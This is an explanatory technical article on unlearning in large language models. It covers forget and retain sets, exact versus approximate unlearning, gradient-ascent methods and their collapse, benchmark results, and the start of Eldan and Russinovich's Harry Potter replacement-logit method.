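# LLM unlearning: removing knowledge or behaviours from trained language models

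## What it means to make a language model forget

Unlearning means changing a trained large language model (LLM) so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The target may be a single passage of text, everything about one person or one series of novels, or a type of answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. The model should keep its other abilities.

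Developers and regulators have three main uses in mind for unlearning: erasing personal data, erasing copyrighted text that went into the training data, and reducing dangerous or harmful output. How far unlearning serves any of them is disputed. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to erasure. Machine learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as stored records, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still up for debate. The three uses also require different tests. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that reveals a sensitive fact about someone breaches privacy whatever words it uses, while copyright protects the wording of a work but not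 its facts.

### How a model holds what it learned

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Given "My cat likes playing with the", a good model puts much of its probability on "ball". It first computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

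$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

The logits depend on the model's weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. At each position in the training text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the cross-entropy loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. If the next token is "ball", the loss is about 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01. The loss is never below zero and has no upper limit. Its gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

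Pre-training repeats this over a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with the rankings. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Unlike training with cross-entropy, this last step doesn't need a text to imitate, only a way to score what the model has written.

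Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, treat unlearning as the negative counterpart of RLHF, which steers a model towards wanted behaviour. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, see a practical advantage in working from bad answers, which are cheap to collect because users and testers report them, whereas good answers often require hired writers. However, a bad answer does not show what the model should say instead.

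Training a neural network doesn't store each fact in a separate place, the way a database stores rows that can be deleted without changing the others. Each training example shifts many weights at once, and every later update starts from weights that the example has already changed. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give this as one reason why nobody can simply subtract an example afterwards. They add that training involves a lot of randomness, for instance in the order of the data, and that no efficient method measures how a single example affected the weights of a deep network.

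Facts also depend on one another. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France should also lose the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France". They also ask whether forgetting Stephen King means forgetting his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or the films that other people made from them.

### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

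In practice, researchers define what a model should forget with examples. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which it should behave as before. In the strict privacy setting, the forget set is a known part of the training data and the retain set is the rest. Work on LLMs uses looser definitions. Liu and colleagues note that the forget examples need not come from the training corpus, since researchers may extract them from the model or write synthetic ones, and they expect the effect to spread to similar text. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on facts embedded in longer passages, which suggest that unlearning works better when the forget examples match the chunks of text used in training.

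Most methods then minimise a sum of two losses, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *D_f* and *D_r* for the forget and retain sets, *x* for a prompt and ℓ for the prediction loss. The number λ sets how heavily the retain set counts. The answer that the model should give after unlearning is *y_f*, which is awkward to choose because the designer has to invent it. It can be a made-up substitute, which risks teaching the model to state falsehoods. It can be a refusal such as "I don't know", which may spread to harmless questions. Or the designer can leave it out and only lower the original answer's probability, but then the forget term does not determine what the model will write instead.

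The retain term offers a choice as well. It can be ordinary cross-entropy on the retain text, or it can hold the model close to a reference model, a frozen copy from before unlearning. For the second option researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the reference model gives "ball" a probability of 0.8 and "string" 0.2, and the changed model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence of the changed model from the reference is 0.5·log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them generally gives a different number. KL divergence compares the whole distribution, whereas cross-entropy on a text uses only the probability of the token that occurs at each position. Keeping the divergence low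 therefore also preserves the other tokens that were likely under the reference model.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The usual ideal is the retrained model: one trained from scratch without the forget set. Since two training runs on the same data produce different weights, the formal definitions compare distributions over models. Write Θ′ for the unlearned model, Θ_R for the retrained one and 𝓛 for the distribution of each over the randomness of training. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. It is approximate, in the general form that Yoon and colleagues give, if

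$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

for a chosen distance and a tolerance τ. The distance may concern the weights themselves or only the models' behaviour on some set of prompts.

Retraining is exact by construction, but it means repeating the whole training run. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the amount of retraining with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each shard is divided into slices, which are added to training one at a time, and the system saves the weights before adding each slice. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, only the model for that person's shard needs retraining, starting from the last weights saved before the data was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight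 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

The scheme is mostly impractical for language models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge even partial retraining too expensive at billions or trillions of weights. The data also has to be split before training starts, so the scheme cannot help with a model that already exists. A newer design, described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), also has to be in place before training. It gathers the knowledge of a topic in a component called a "sink", which the operator can switch off. With the Harry Potter sink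 off, the model matched a retrained one on a measure computed from 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. Given the first words of the series, it continued with fluent prose about a city council.

That leaves approximate methods, which adjust the finished model. Few of them are proven to produce a model close to a retrained one, and for a commercial LLM there is usually no retrained model to compare with. Qiu and colleagues therefore use a working goal: the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Approximate methods may also be limited in principle. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that if two models are trained on the same data in different orders, gradient ascent on the same forget set makes their behaviour diverge exponentially fast. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to the retrained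 model. The proof is for ridge regression, a linear method much simpler than an LLM, but the problem is general enough to be a concern, because a method that uses only the current weights and the forget set has no record of the order of training.

### Two goals under one name

A model retrained without the forget set may still answer the forget set's questions correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes whose forget set contains two circles and a star. After retraining without those three, the model still recognises the two circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because there are few other stars. A model that faithfully imitated the retrained one would therefore still recognise the circles.

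Forgetting a training example removes only the difference that training on it made. One standard measure of this difference, the memorisation score, is the probability that the model gets an example right when the example was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. The score should be high for an unusual private phone number and close to zero for the capital of France, since deleting one page that mentions Paris would change almost nothing.

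That suits a deletion request, but not a developer who wants the model to lose every circle, or every recipe for a nerve agent, wherever it learned them. Triantafillou and colleagues call the narrower task "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the broader one, whose ideal is a model trained without *any* example of the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction but reserve "machine unlearning" for the narrower task of matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They classify everything else as suppression, editing, refusal or another category. Most papers still use "unlearning" for all of these.

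The disagreement goes a little beyond vocabulary. Triantafillou and colleagues still define the broader goal by a retrained model, though they admit that a few examples do not fully specify the behaviour they represent. Yoon and colleagues treat "forget how to make bombs" as a matter of policy, since somebody must decide whether to remove general chemistry too. This seems more realistic for dangerous knowledge, because nobody could list every document that contributed to it. But a retrained model can also be the more demanding standard. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the solutions had made the model better at mathematics in general, refusing those problems would not be enough, because a model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement.

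### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can either remove knowledge, by changing the weights so that it can no longer be recovered from them, or suppress it, by stopping the model from expressing what its weights still hold. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify methods by which of the two their designers intended. They suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

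However, a method intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, as intended for removal, but they report growing evidence that such methods behave like suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) proposes three levels, from suppressed behaviour, through weakened internal representations, to true forgetting, and places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level. All three levels can look the same to a user asking ordinary questions.

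Removing data from the training set also does not guarantee that a model will stop outputting it. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. It may also infer a person's health from the records of similar people if a user includes a few details about that person in the prompt.

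### The forerunner

LLM unlearning in its present form goes back to Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, who wanted to protect private text without retraining. Their method takes the ordinary training loss for a passage of tokens *x*₁ to *x_T*,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

and maximises it. There is no retain term and no replacement answer.

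They tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of openly released models, with 200-token passages known to be easy to extract. A passage counted as forgotten once two measures, extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy, fell to their averages for text the model had never seen. To measure extraction likelihood, they gave the model openings of varying length from the passage and counted how many ten-token runs in its continuation also occurred in the true one. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model's top guess gets right. The table shows the results of forgetting 32 passages at once, in per cent except for the dialogue score.

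| Model size (weights) | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy | Average on nine benchmarks | Dialogue score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model was almost unharmed, while the smallest lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 avoided nearly all of that damage.

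The criterion stands in for comparison with a retrained model, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model went past it and reproduced the forgotten passages less well than unseen text. Its extraction likelihood was 1.6 per cent on the forgotten passages, compared with an average of 5.53 per cent on unseen text. The criterion also tests only exact strings, so a model could pass it and still give the same private fact in other words.

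One of the passages was a publisher's list of office addresses. Before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model completed it perfectly from the first 100 tokens. Afterwards it reproduced about 3 per cent of the rest, and wrote "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome." in place of the New Zealand and British addresses.

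## Gradient ascent and the three-part loss of Yao et al.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) added a retain term and a term for replacement answers, neither of which Jang and colleagues had used. They also changed the target from memorised passages to whole kinds of behaviour, such as giving harmful answers. Later papers call their method LLMU and use it as a baseline.

### Learning from bad answers alone

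The method starts from a forget set of prompts paired with unwanted answers, such as a question about hurting people and a harmful reply that a user reported. The developer has no good answers to these prompts and no other model that could write them.

Bad answers are cheap to collect, and Yao and colleagues also argued that a team that can't afford to hire writers or run RLHF should first stop the harmful answers, even if the model produces nonsense in their place. Their reason was that a user who asks hundreds of questions may lose trust after one harmful answer, however good the others are. Gradient ascent suits this aim because it directly lowers the probability of harmful output. Before unlearning, a model asked how to hurt people might give a high probability to "Gun" or "Poison" as the next word, and ascent lowers that probability without needing to know which word would be better.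 Yao and colleagues admitted that the technique had a reputation for being coarse, but expected large models to have enough capacity to tolerate it.

Yao and colleagues set four goals. The model's answers to the forget prompts should differ substantially from the unwanted ones, and this effect should generalise to similar prompts that were not in the forget set. Answers to normal prompts should stay close to those of the original model. The procedure should also require far less computation than retraining. They explicitly did not aim to match a retrained model.

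### The three losses

Each training step moves the weights θ against three gradients at once:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1\nabla\mathcal{L}_{fgt} - \epsilon_2\nabla\mathcal{L}_{rdn} - \epsilon_3\nabla\mathcal{L}_{nor}$$

The numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ weight the three losses. The first two losses use *L*(*x*, *y*; θ), the training loss that Jang and colleagues maximised, but sum it only over the |*y*| tokens of the answer *y*, not the prompt *x*. Yao and colleagues found this much more effective than applying ascent to the prompt as well.

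The forget loss is the cross-entropy of the unwanted answers with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{fgt} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} L(x,y;\theta_t)$$

Gradient descent on this loss is the same as gradient ascent on the original one, so it makes the unwanted answers less likely. Without this loss, the method would be ordinary fine-tuning on irrelevant answers, and nothing would directly make the unwanted ones less likely.

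The mismatch loss trains the model to respond to the forget prompts with answers to unrelated questions. These come from a set *Y_rdn*, which the developer can collect from the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rdn} = \sum_{x\in D_f}\frac{1}{|Y_{rdn}|}\sum_{y\in Y_{rdn}} L(x,y;\theta_t)$$

After this training, one model answered "Who can I steal money from?" with a remark about the mass of the solar system. A model can stop giving a harmful answer either by losing that particular answer or by losing the ability to write coherent text. The random-answer term is meant to work against the second outcome by training the model on answers that are irrelevant but grammatical.

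Yao and colleagues gave another reason in an appendix. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on an unwanted answer. A small ascent step of size λ raises that loss by about λ‖*g*‖², which is very little when *g* is small, as it is when the model is almost certain of the answer. Adding the mismatch loss changes the rise to about

$$\lambda\|g\|^2 - \lambda\, g\cdot g_{rdn}$$

where *g_rdn* is the gradient for the random answer. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the new term speeds up forgetting. If they point the same way, it slows forgetting down. Yao and colleagues could only hope that some of the random answers would be of the helpful kind, so this argument is weaker than the one about coherent text.

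The last loss protects normal behaviour. It compares the changing model with the original θ°, its reference model, at every position of the answers in the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{nor} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta^o}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$$

This is the forward KL divergence, which puts the reference model first. Suppose the reference model gives "ball" a probability of 0.8 and "string" 0.2, and the changed model has drifted to 0.999 and 0.001. The forward divergence is about 0.88, and it grows without limit as the probability of "string" approaches zero. With the two models swapped, the divergence is only about 0.22 and hardly rises from there. The forward version therefore forces the model to keep every continuation that was reasonably likely before. Without such a term, gradient ascent also ruins normal answers.

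### What happened during training

Yao and colleagues first ran gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, an openly released model. The forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on the forget set had passed 60. If that is an average per token, the model was giving each token of the recorded answers a probability of around 10⁻²⁶. The model was still writing harmful replies, and it did not stop and print whitespace until about 1,000 batches. The loss measures only how unlikely the recorded wording is, so a model can make that wording practically impossible and still write something equally harmful. Yao and colleagues concluded that the loss was a poor measure of whether unlearning had succeeded, and that training had to continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss rose sharply.

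By then, the model's answers to normal questions had collapsed as well. When asked about the languages of Europe, it printed "Answer:" over and over. Training on normal answers with cross-entropy did not protect them well, and the KL term worked best.

The format of the retain set also mattered. If the forget set consists of questions and answers while the retain set is prose from books, the model can learn to fail on questions whatever their subject, and so only appear to have forgotten the target material. When the forget set contained harmful questions, Yao and colleagues therefore used TruthfulQA, which also consists of questions and answers, as the retain set.

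### Harm, copyright and hallucination

The main experiments used OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. Each unlearning run took 1,000 batches of one or two examples. In the results tables, "GA" (gradient ascent) refers to runs that omit the mismatch loss but keep the KL term, which makes them milder than gradient ascent alone. The loss weights needed tuning for each model, and ε₁ ranged from 0.05 to 2 in the harmfulness runs.

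For harmfulness, the team used a moderation model to judge the replies to 200 prompts from the forget set and 200 similar prompts not used in unlearning. For copyright, they first fine-tuned each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to make sure it had learned the text. They then gave it 200 characters from the book and compared the next 200 characters it generated with the original. A completion counted as a leak if its BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, passed a threshold. For hallucination, the forget set held wrong answers to misleading questions from the HaluEval dataset. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was at least 10 per cent more similar to the wrong answer than to the right one.

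Each pair of percentages in the table gives the rate of unwanted answers, first on forget-set prompts and then on similar unseen prompts. Diversity is the share of unique tokens in the answers to forget-set prompts, listed in order for the original model, gradient ascent, and gradient ascent with mismatch.

| Task and model | Original | Gradient ascent | With mismatch | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
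| Harm, OPT-1.3B | 47 / 53 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 7 | 0.787, 0.118, 0.832 |
| Harm, OPT-2.7B | 52.5 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 0.823, 0.206, 0.275 |
| Harm, Llama 2 | 54 / 51.5 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 0.355, 0.953, 0.240 |
| Copyright, OPT-1.3B | 15 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.828, 0.007, 0.007 |
| Copyright, OPT-2.7B | 74 / 70 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.819, 0.007, 0.007 |
| Copyright, Llama 2 | 81 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.667, 0.007, 0.007 |
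| Hallucination, OPT-1.3B | 58.5 / 60 | 11 / 9 | 15 / 10.5 | 0.852, 0.015, 0.033 |
| Hallucination, OPT-2.7B | 60 / 55 | 10.5 / 9 | 12.5 / 12.5 | 0.846, 0.001, 0.058 |
| Hallucination, Llama 2 | 49.5 / 45.5 | 13 / 8.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 0.435, 0.035, 0.009 |

The unwanted answers almost vanished, even on unseen prompts, but the low diversity scores show that this was because the models' output had degenerated. In the copyright runs the models mostly repeated a single character, and in the hallucination runs they produced little more. Two harm runs were exceptions with high diversity scores, but their output was also poor. Llama 2 scored 0.953 after gradient ascent, yet most of its published samples are long strings of "texttt" repeated without a space. OPT-1.3B with mismatch scored 0.832, but five of its seven published answers to forget-set prompts are whitespace and one is the single letter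 "I".

The hallucination result has another weakness. Unlearning a wrong answer to one question can't teach a model the truth about another, so Yao and colleagues wanted the model to learn which kind of question to leave unanswered. They relied on it to tell HaluEval's questions, which are deliberately misleading, from TruthfulQA's, which they describe as straightforward. Relying on that difference is uncomfortably close to the format shortcut they had warned about.

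The evidence that the mismatch loss helps on normal prompts is mixed. In the harm experiment, a reward model scored the version with mismatch higher for all three base models. The answers became more similar to the original model's for OPT-1.3B, but less similar for OPT-2.7B and Llama 2. For both OPT models the reward rose above the original model's, which Yao and colleagues attribute mostly to chance in sampling. The published answers are no better than the original's. Asked what happens if you go out in the cold with wet hair, OPT-1.3B with mismatch began its answer "It turns into snow but freezes the trees".

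### The comparison with RLHF

The paper's best-known claim is that unlearning achieved better alignment than RLHF in 2 per cent of the computing time. Yao and colleagues kept it in the abstract when NeurIPS published the paper in 2024. The comparison used the OPT-1.3B model and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and ran on a single processor. The RLHF run began with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and used mostly default settings.

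| Method | Harmful, forget-set prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Diversity | Reward on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | −3.599 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34% | 38% | 0.801 | −2.916 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 | −3.212 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | −3.838 |
| Ascent with mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | −2.982 |
| Ascent with template | 1% | 3% | 0.864 | −3.257 |

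With 200 prompts in each test, gradient ascent produced two harmful answers to forget-set prompts and RLHF produced eight, but gradient ascent did so largely by outputting whitespace. A program that always returned blank output would presumably have a harmful rate of zero, lower than any method in the table. The version with mismatch produced more varied text, as measured by the diversity score. It gave slightly more harmful answers than RLHF on forget-set prompts (twelve against eight) and about as many on unseen prompts.

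Yao and colleagues wrote that they expected nonsense outputs, and that this was the best anyone could do without examples of good answers. They also preferred no answer to a wrong one. This is a reasonable defence of the method, because a blank reply to a request for help with a crime does little damage. But it does not support the claim of better alignment than RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful as well as harmless. The method takes only 2 per cent of RLHF's computing time, but it achieves a narrower result.

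Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the random answers in the mismatch loss with a fixed sentence, "I can't assist it", shown in the template row of the table. Harm stayed as low as with gradient ascent and diversity rose to 0.864, although a short sentence without repeated words will score well on diversity however often the model uses it. They suggested an even simpler fix, a filter that detects nonsense and replaces it with the same sentence. The template is technically a positive example, since somebody had to decide what the model should say, but it takes only one line to write. They saw no significant difference in their metrics between templated and random answers, though a user would notice the difference immediately.

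### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

For a single token with probability *p*, the forget loss is log *p*, which has no minimum because it falls towards minus infinity as *p* approaches zero. Halving *p* always lowers the loss by about 0.69, whether *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.25 or from one in a million to one in two million. The second change makes no visible difference to what the model writes. In reinforcement learning terms, every forget-set answer receives the same fixed penalty however unlikely it has become.

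The gradient doesn't fade either. With respect to the token's logit *z*, it is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

Gradient ascent pushes *p* towards 0 and the gradient towards its maximum size of 1, whereas in ordinary training the gradient shrinks to zero as *p* rises towards 1, and learning settles down. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that, for a standard type of network layer, the logits grow without bound under gradient ascent as the loss nears its maximum, which can make the final layer's weights or gradients very large.

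Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, located the problem in one factor. The gradient of log *p* with respect to the weights is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

As a token becomes unlikely, the gradient of *p* shrinks, but division by *p* cancels the shrinkage, so tokens that the model has already forgotten keep receiving a strong push. Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. This removes the 1/*p* factor, and the push on the logit becomes *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as *p* does.

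They also measured the damage to Llama 2 on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. At each step they compared the direction of the unlearning update with the directions that would improve the model on the forget set and on other data. The harm to performance on the other data closely matched the forgetting in size and timing, and most of it occurred between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. But when they kept the amount of unlearning under control, even plain gradient ascent could do more good than harm. Whether the model collapses depends on when the operator stops, and the operator can't tell from the loss when to do so.

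Even with a retain term, the objective can in theory fall without limit, because the forget loss has no lower bound, although the mismatch and KL losses of Yao and colleagues can't fall below zero. In practice, the extra terms counteract the forget loss. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) found that gradient ascent with a retain term can settle at a balance point, while without one the loss on retained data explodes within tens of steps and the model's utility score drops to 0.000. It left plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". Other researchers replaced the forget loss. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named the problem "catastrophic collapse" and proposed a bounded loss derived from preference learning. *BLADE* (2026) instead makes the model more uncertain about the next token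 until the uncertainty reaches a set share of its maximum.

### When the data overlap

A bounded loss would not answer an objection from Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. Suppose the forget set is a random sample of the training data. A model retrained without it should do about as well on those examples as on any new ones. They prove that the probability of a gap of ε or more between the two accuracies is at most

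$$2\exp(-2|F|\varepsilon^2)$$

where |*F*| is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points is below 1.4 per cent. If a retrained model would get 90 per cent of the forget set right, a method that drives its accuracy to zero has moved away from the retrained model.

They also give an example in logistic regression, a simple classification method, in which the retrained model and the gradient ascent solution lie on opposite sides of the original model. Every step towards that solution moves the model further from the retrained one, so even stopping early is worse than doing nothing. In their experiments on image classifiers, most runs either barely changed the model or broke it.

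This is a strong objection to using gradient ascent for deletion requests, where the retrained model is the standard. It matters less for harmful answers, which a developer may want to eliminate even if a retrained model would still produce some. The experiments also did not include language models. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces earlier results that hint at the same effect in language models. These results measure the gap between a model's text and that of a model standing in for the retrained one. On passages from Harry Potter, the gap for OPT-2.7B rose from 1.53 to 2.73 after gradient ascent and to 2.46 after the full method of Yao and colleagues. For Llama 2, however, the full method cut the gap from 3.66 to 0.20.

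### Later tests of the method

The same comparison indicates how much the extra losses help. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For OPT-2.7B, it was 15.6 before unlearning, about 10⁷¹ after plain gradient ascent and 15.8 after the three-part method. Pang and colleagues' own method mixes ordinary answers into gradient ascent, much as the mismatch loss does, but has no KL term. In its reported settings for OPT-2.7B, perplexity was still 670,000 or more.

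The three-part method protected models less well in other tests. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) applied it to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a forget set about biology, and perplexity rose from 7.9 to about two billion. In another run, on hazardous biology, a Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65.1 to 51.2 per cent.

The forgetting was also not always thorough. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, with 25 per cent the score expected from guessing. An early version of the paper gives the original Zephyr 65.5 per cent on biology and 58.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reprints scores of 59.5 and 44.7 after unlearning with the method of Yao et al. The original scores may differ slightly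 between versions of the paper, but the model had clearly lost more general knowledge than dangerous knowledge. These results are evidence against the expectation that a large model would keep its general abilities despite the damage.

Broken models still get misleadingly good unlearning scores. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) planted strings in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then applied gradient ascent. At the lightest setting, the model still revealed about 87 per cent of the strings. At the three heavier settings it revealed none, but it also failed every ordinary question, so the paper treats the zero as uninformative.

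Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found that models treated with gradient ascent seemed to admit ignorance but were choosing answers by their position in the list. The researchers added "I don't know" as an extra option to multiple-choice questions about forgotten material, and the models chose it remarkably often. The models kept choosing that option when its text was replaced with "I like the weather in California", but the rate fell towards chance when the researchers shuffled the order of the options.

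Recent work either avoids gradient ascent or surrounds it with other terms. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, train the model to memorise the forget set even better, using ordinary descent and a KL term on the retain set, and then move the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{for} = \theta_{ref} + \alpha\,(\theta_{ref}-\theta_{mem})$$

If a weight rises from 2.0 to 2.3 during memorisation, then with α = 1 it becomes 1.7 in the final model. The memorisation loss has a lower bound, and α sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. On TOFU with Llama 2, the best version scored 0.068 for forgetting, where the retrained model scores 1, and 0.653 for utility. Yao et al.'s method scored 0.054 and 0.634 in the same test, so the gain was small, and both methods were far from the retrained model on forgetting.

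*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) keeps all three kinds of loss but applies them only to selected layers. Its mismatch term pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, in any direction, rather than training the model on random answers. The term therefore once again does not specify what the new answer should be.

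## Replacing the answer: Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment

Yao and colleagues' method did not specify what a model should write in place of an unwanted answer, and the models mostly wrote whitespace or repeated characters. At about the same time, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, worked out a replacement for every token of the text they wanted a model to forget. Their forget set was J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels, and their main test case was the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Their ideal was a Llama 2 retrained without the novels, which they aimed to approximate with little compute. Yao and colleagues had explicitly declined to take a retrained model as their ideal.

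### Two problems with reversing the loss

The obvious approach is to penalise the model whenever it predicts the next token of the novels correctly. Eldan and Russinovich reported that this did not work well for them, and gave two examples to explain why. The first is the unfinished sentence

> Harry Potter went up to him and said, "Hello. My name is

The next word is "Harry", which anyone can guess from the start of the sentence without having read the books. Penalising the model for predicting it would not make the model forget the novels, and would damage its grasp of the words "my name is". Most tokens in a novel can likewise be predicted by knowing the language, without knowing the plot.

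The second example is "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Llama 2 assigned nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Gradient ascent on "Ron" starts slowly because the gradient is small while the probability is high. The probability that "Ron" loses goes mostly to "Hermione". As an invented example, suppose the model gives "Ron" 0.60, "Hermione" 0.39 and everything else 0.01. If training lowers only the logit of "Ron" until its probability is 0.30, "Hermione" rises to about 0.68 and everything else to less than 0.02, so the model will still almost always give a correct answer.

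The training requires a plausible alternative to "Ron" that has nothing to do with the books. For each token, Eldan and Russinovich therefore asked what a model not trained on the novels would have predicted instead. They called this the generic prediction.

### The reinforced model

No version of Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter was available, but it was easy to make one trained on more of it. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the original model further on the novels (2.1 million tokens) and on about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They called the result the reinforced model, though the fine-tuning used the usual cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning.

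The reinforced model brings up Harry Potter with very little prompting. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, although nothing in the prompt mentions the books. Comparing its logits with those of the original, or baseline, model therefore helps to identify the tokens that belong to the novels, since these are the ones whose logits rise. The generic logits are the baseline logits with a multiple of that rise taken away:

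$$v_{generic} = v_{baseline} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{reinforced} - v_{baseline}\big)$$

Each *v* is a list with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without it, the formula would raise the logit of any token that had become less likely during the extra training, whether or not the token suited the sentence. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5, so if a token's logit rose by 1 in the reinforced model, its generic logit is lowered by 5.

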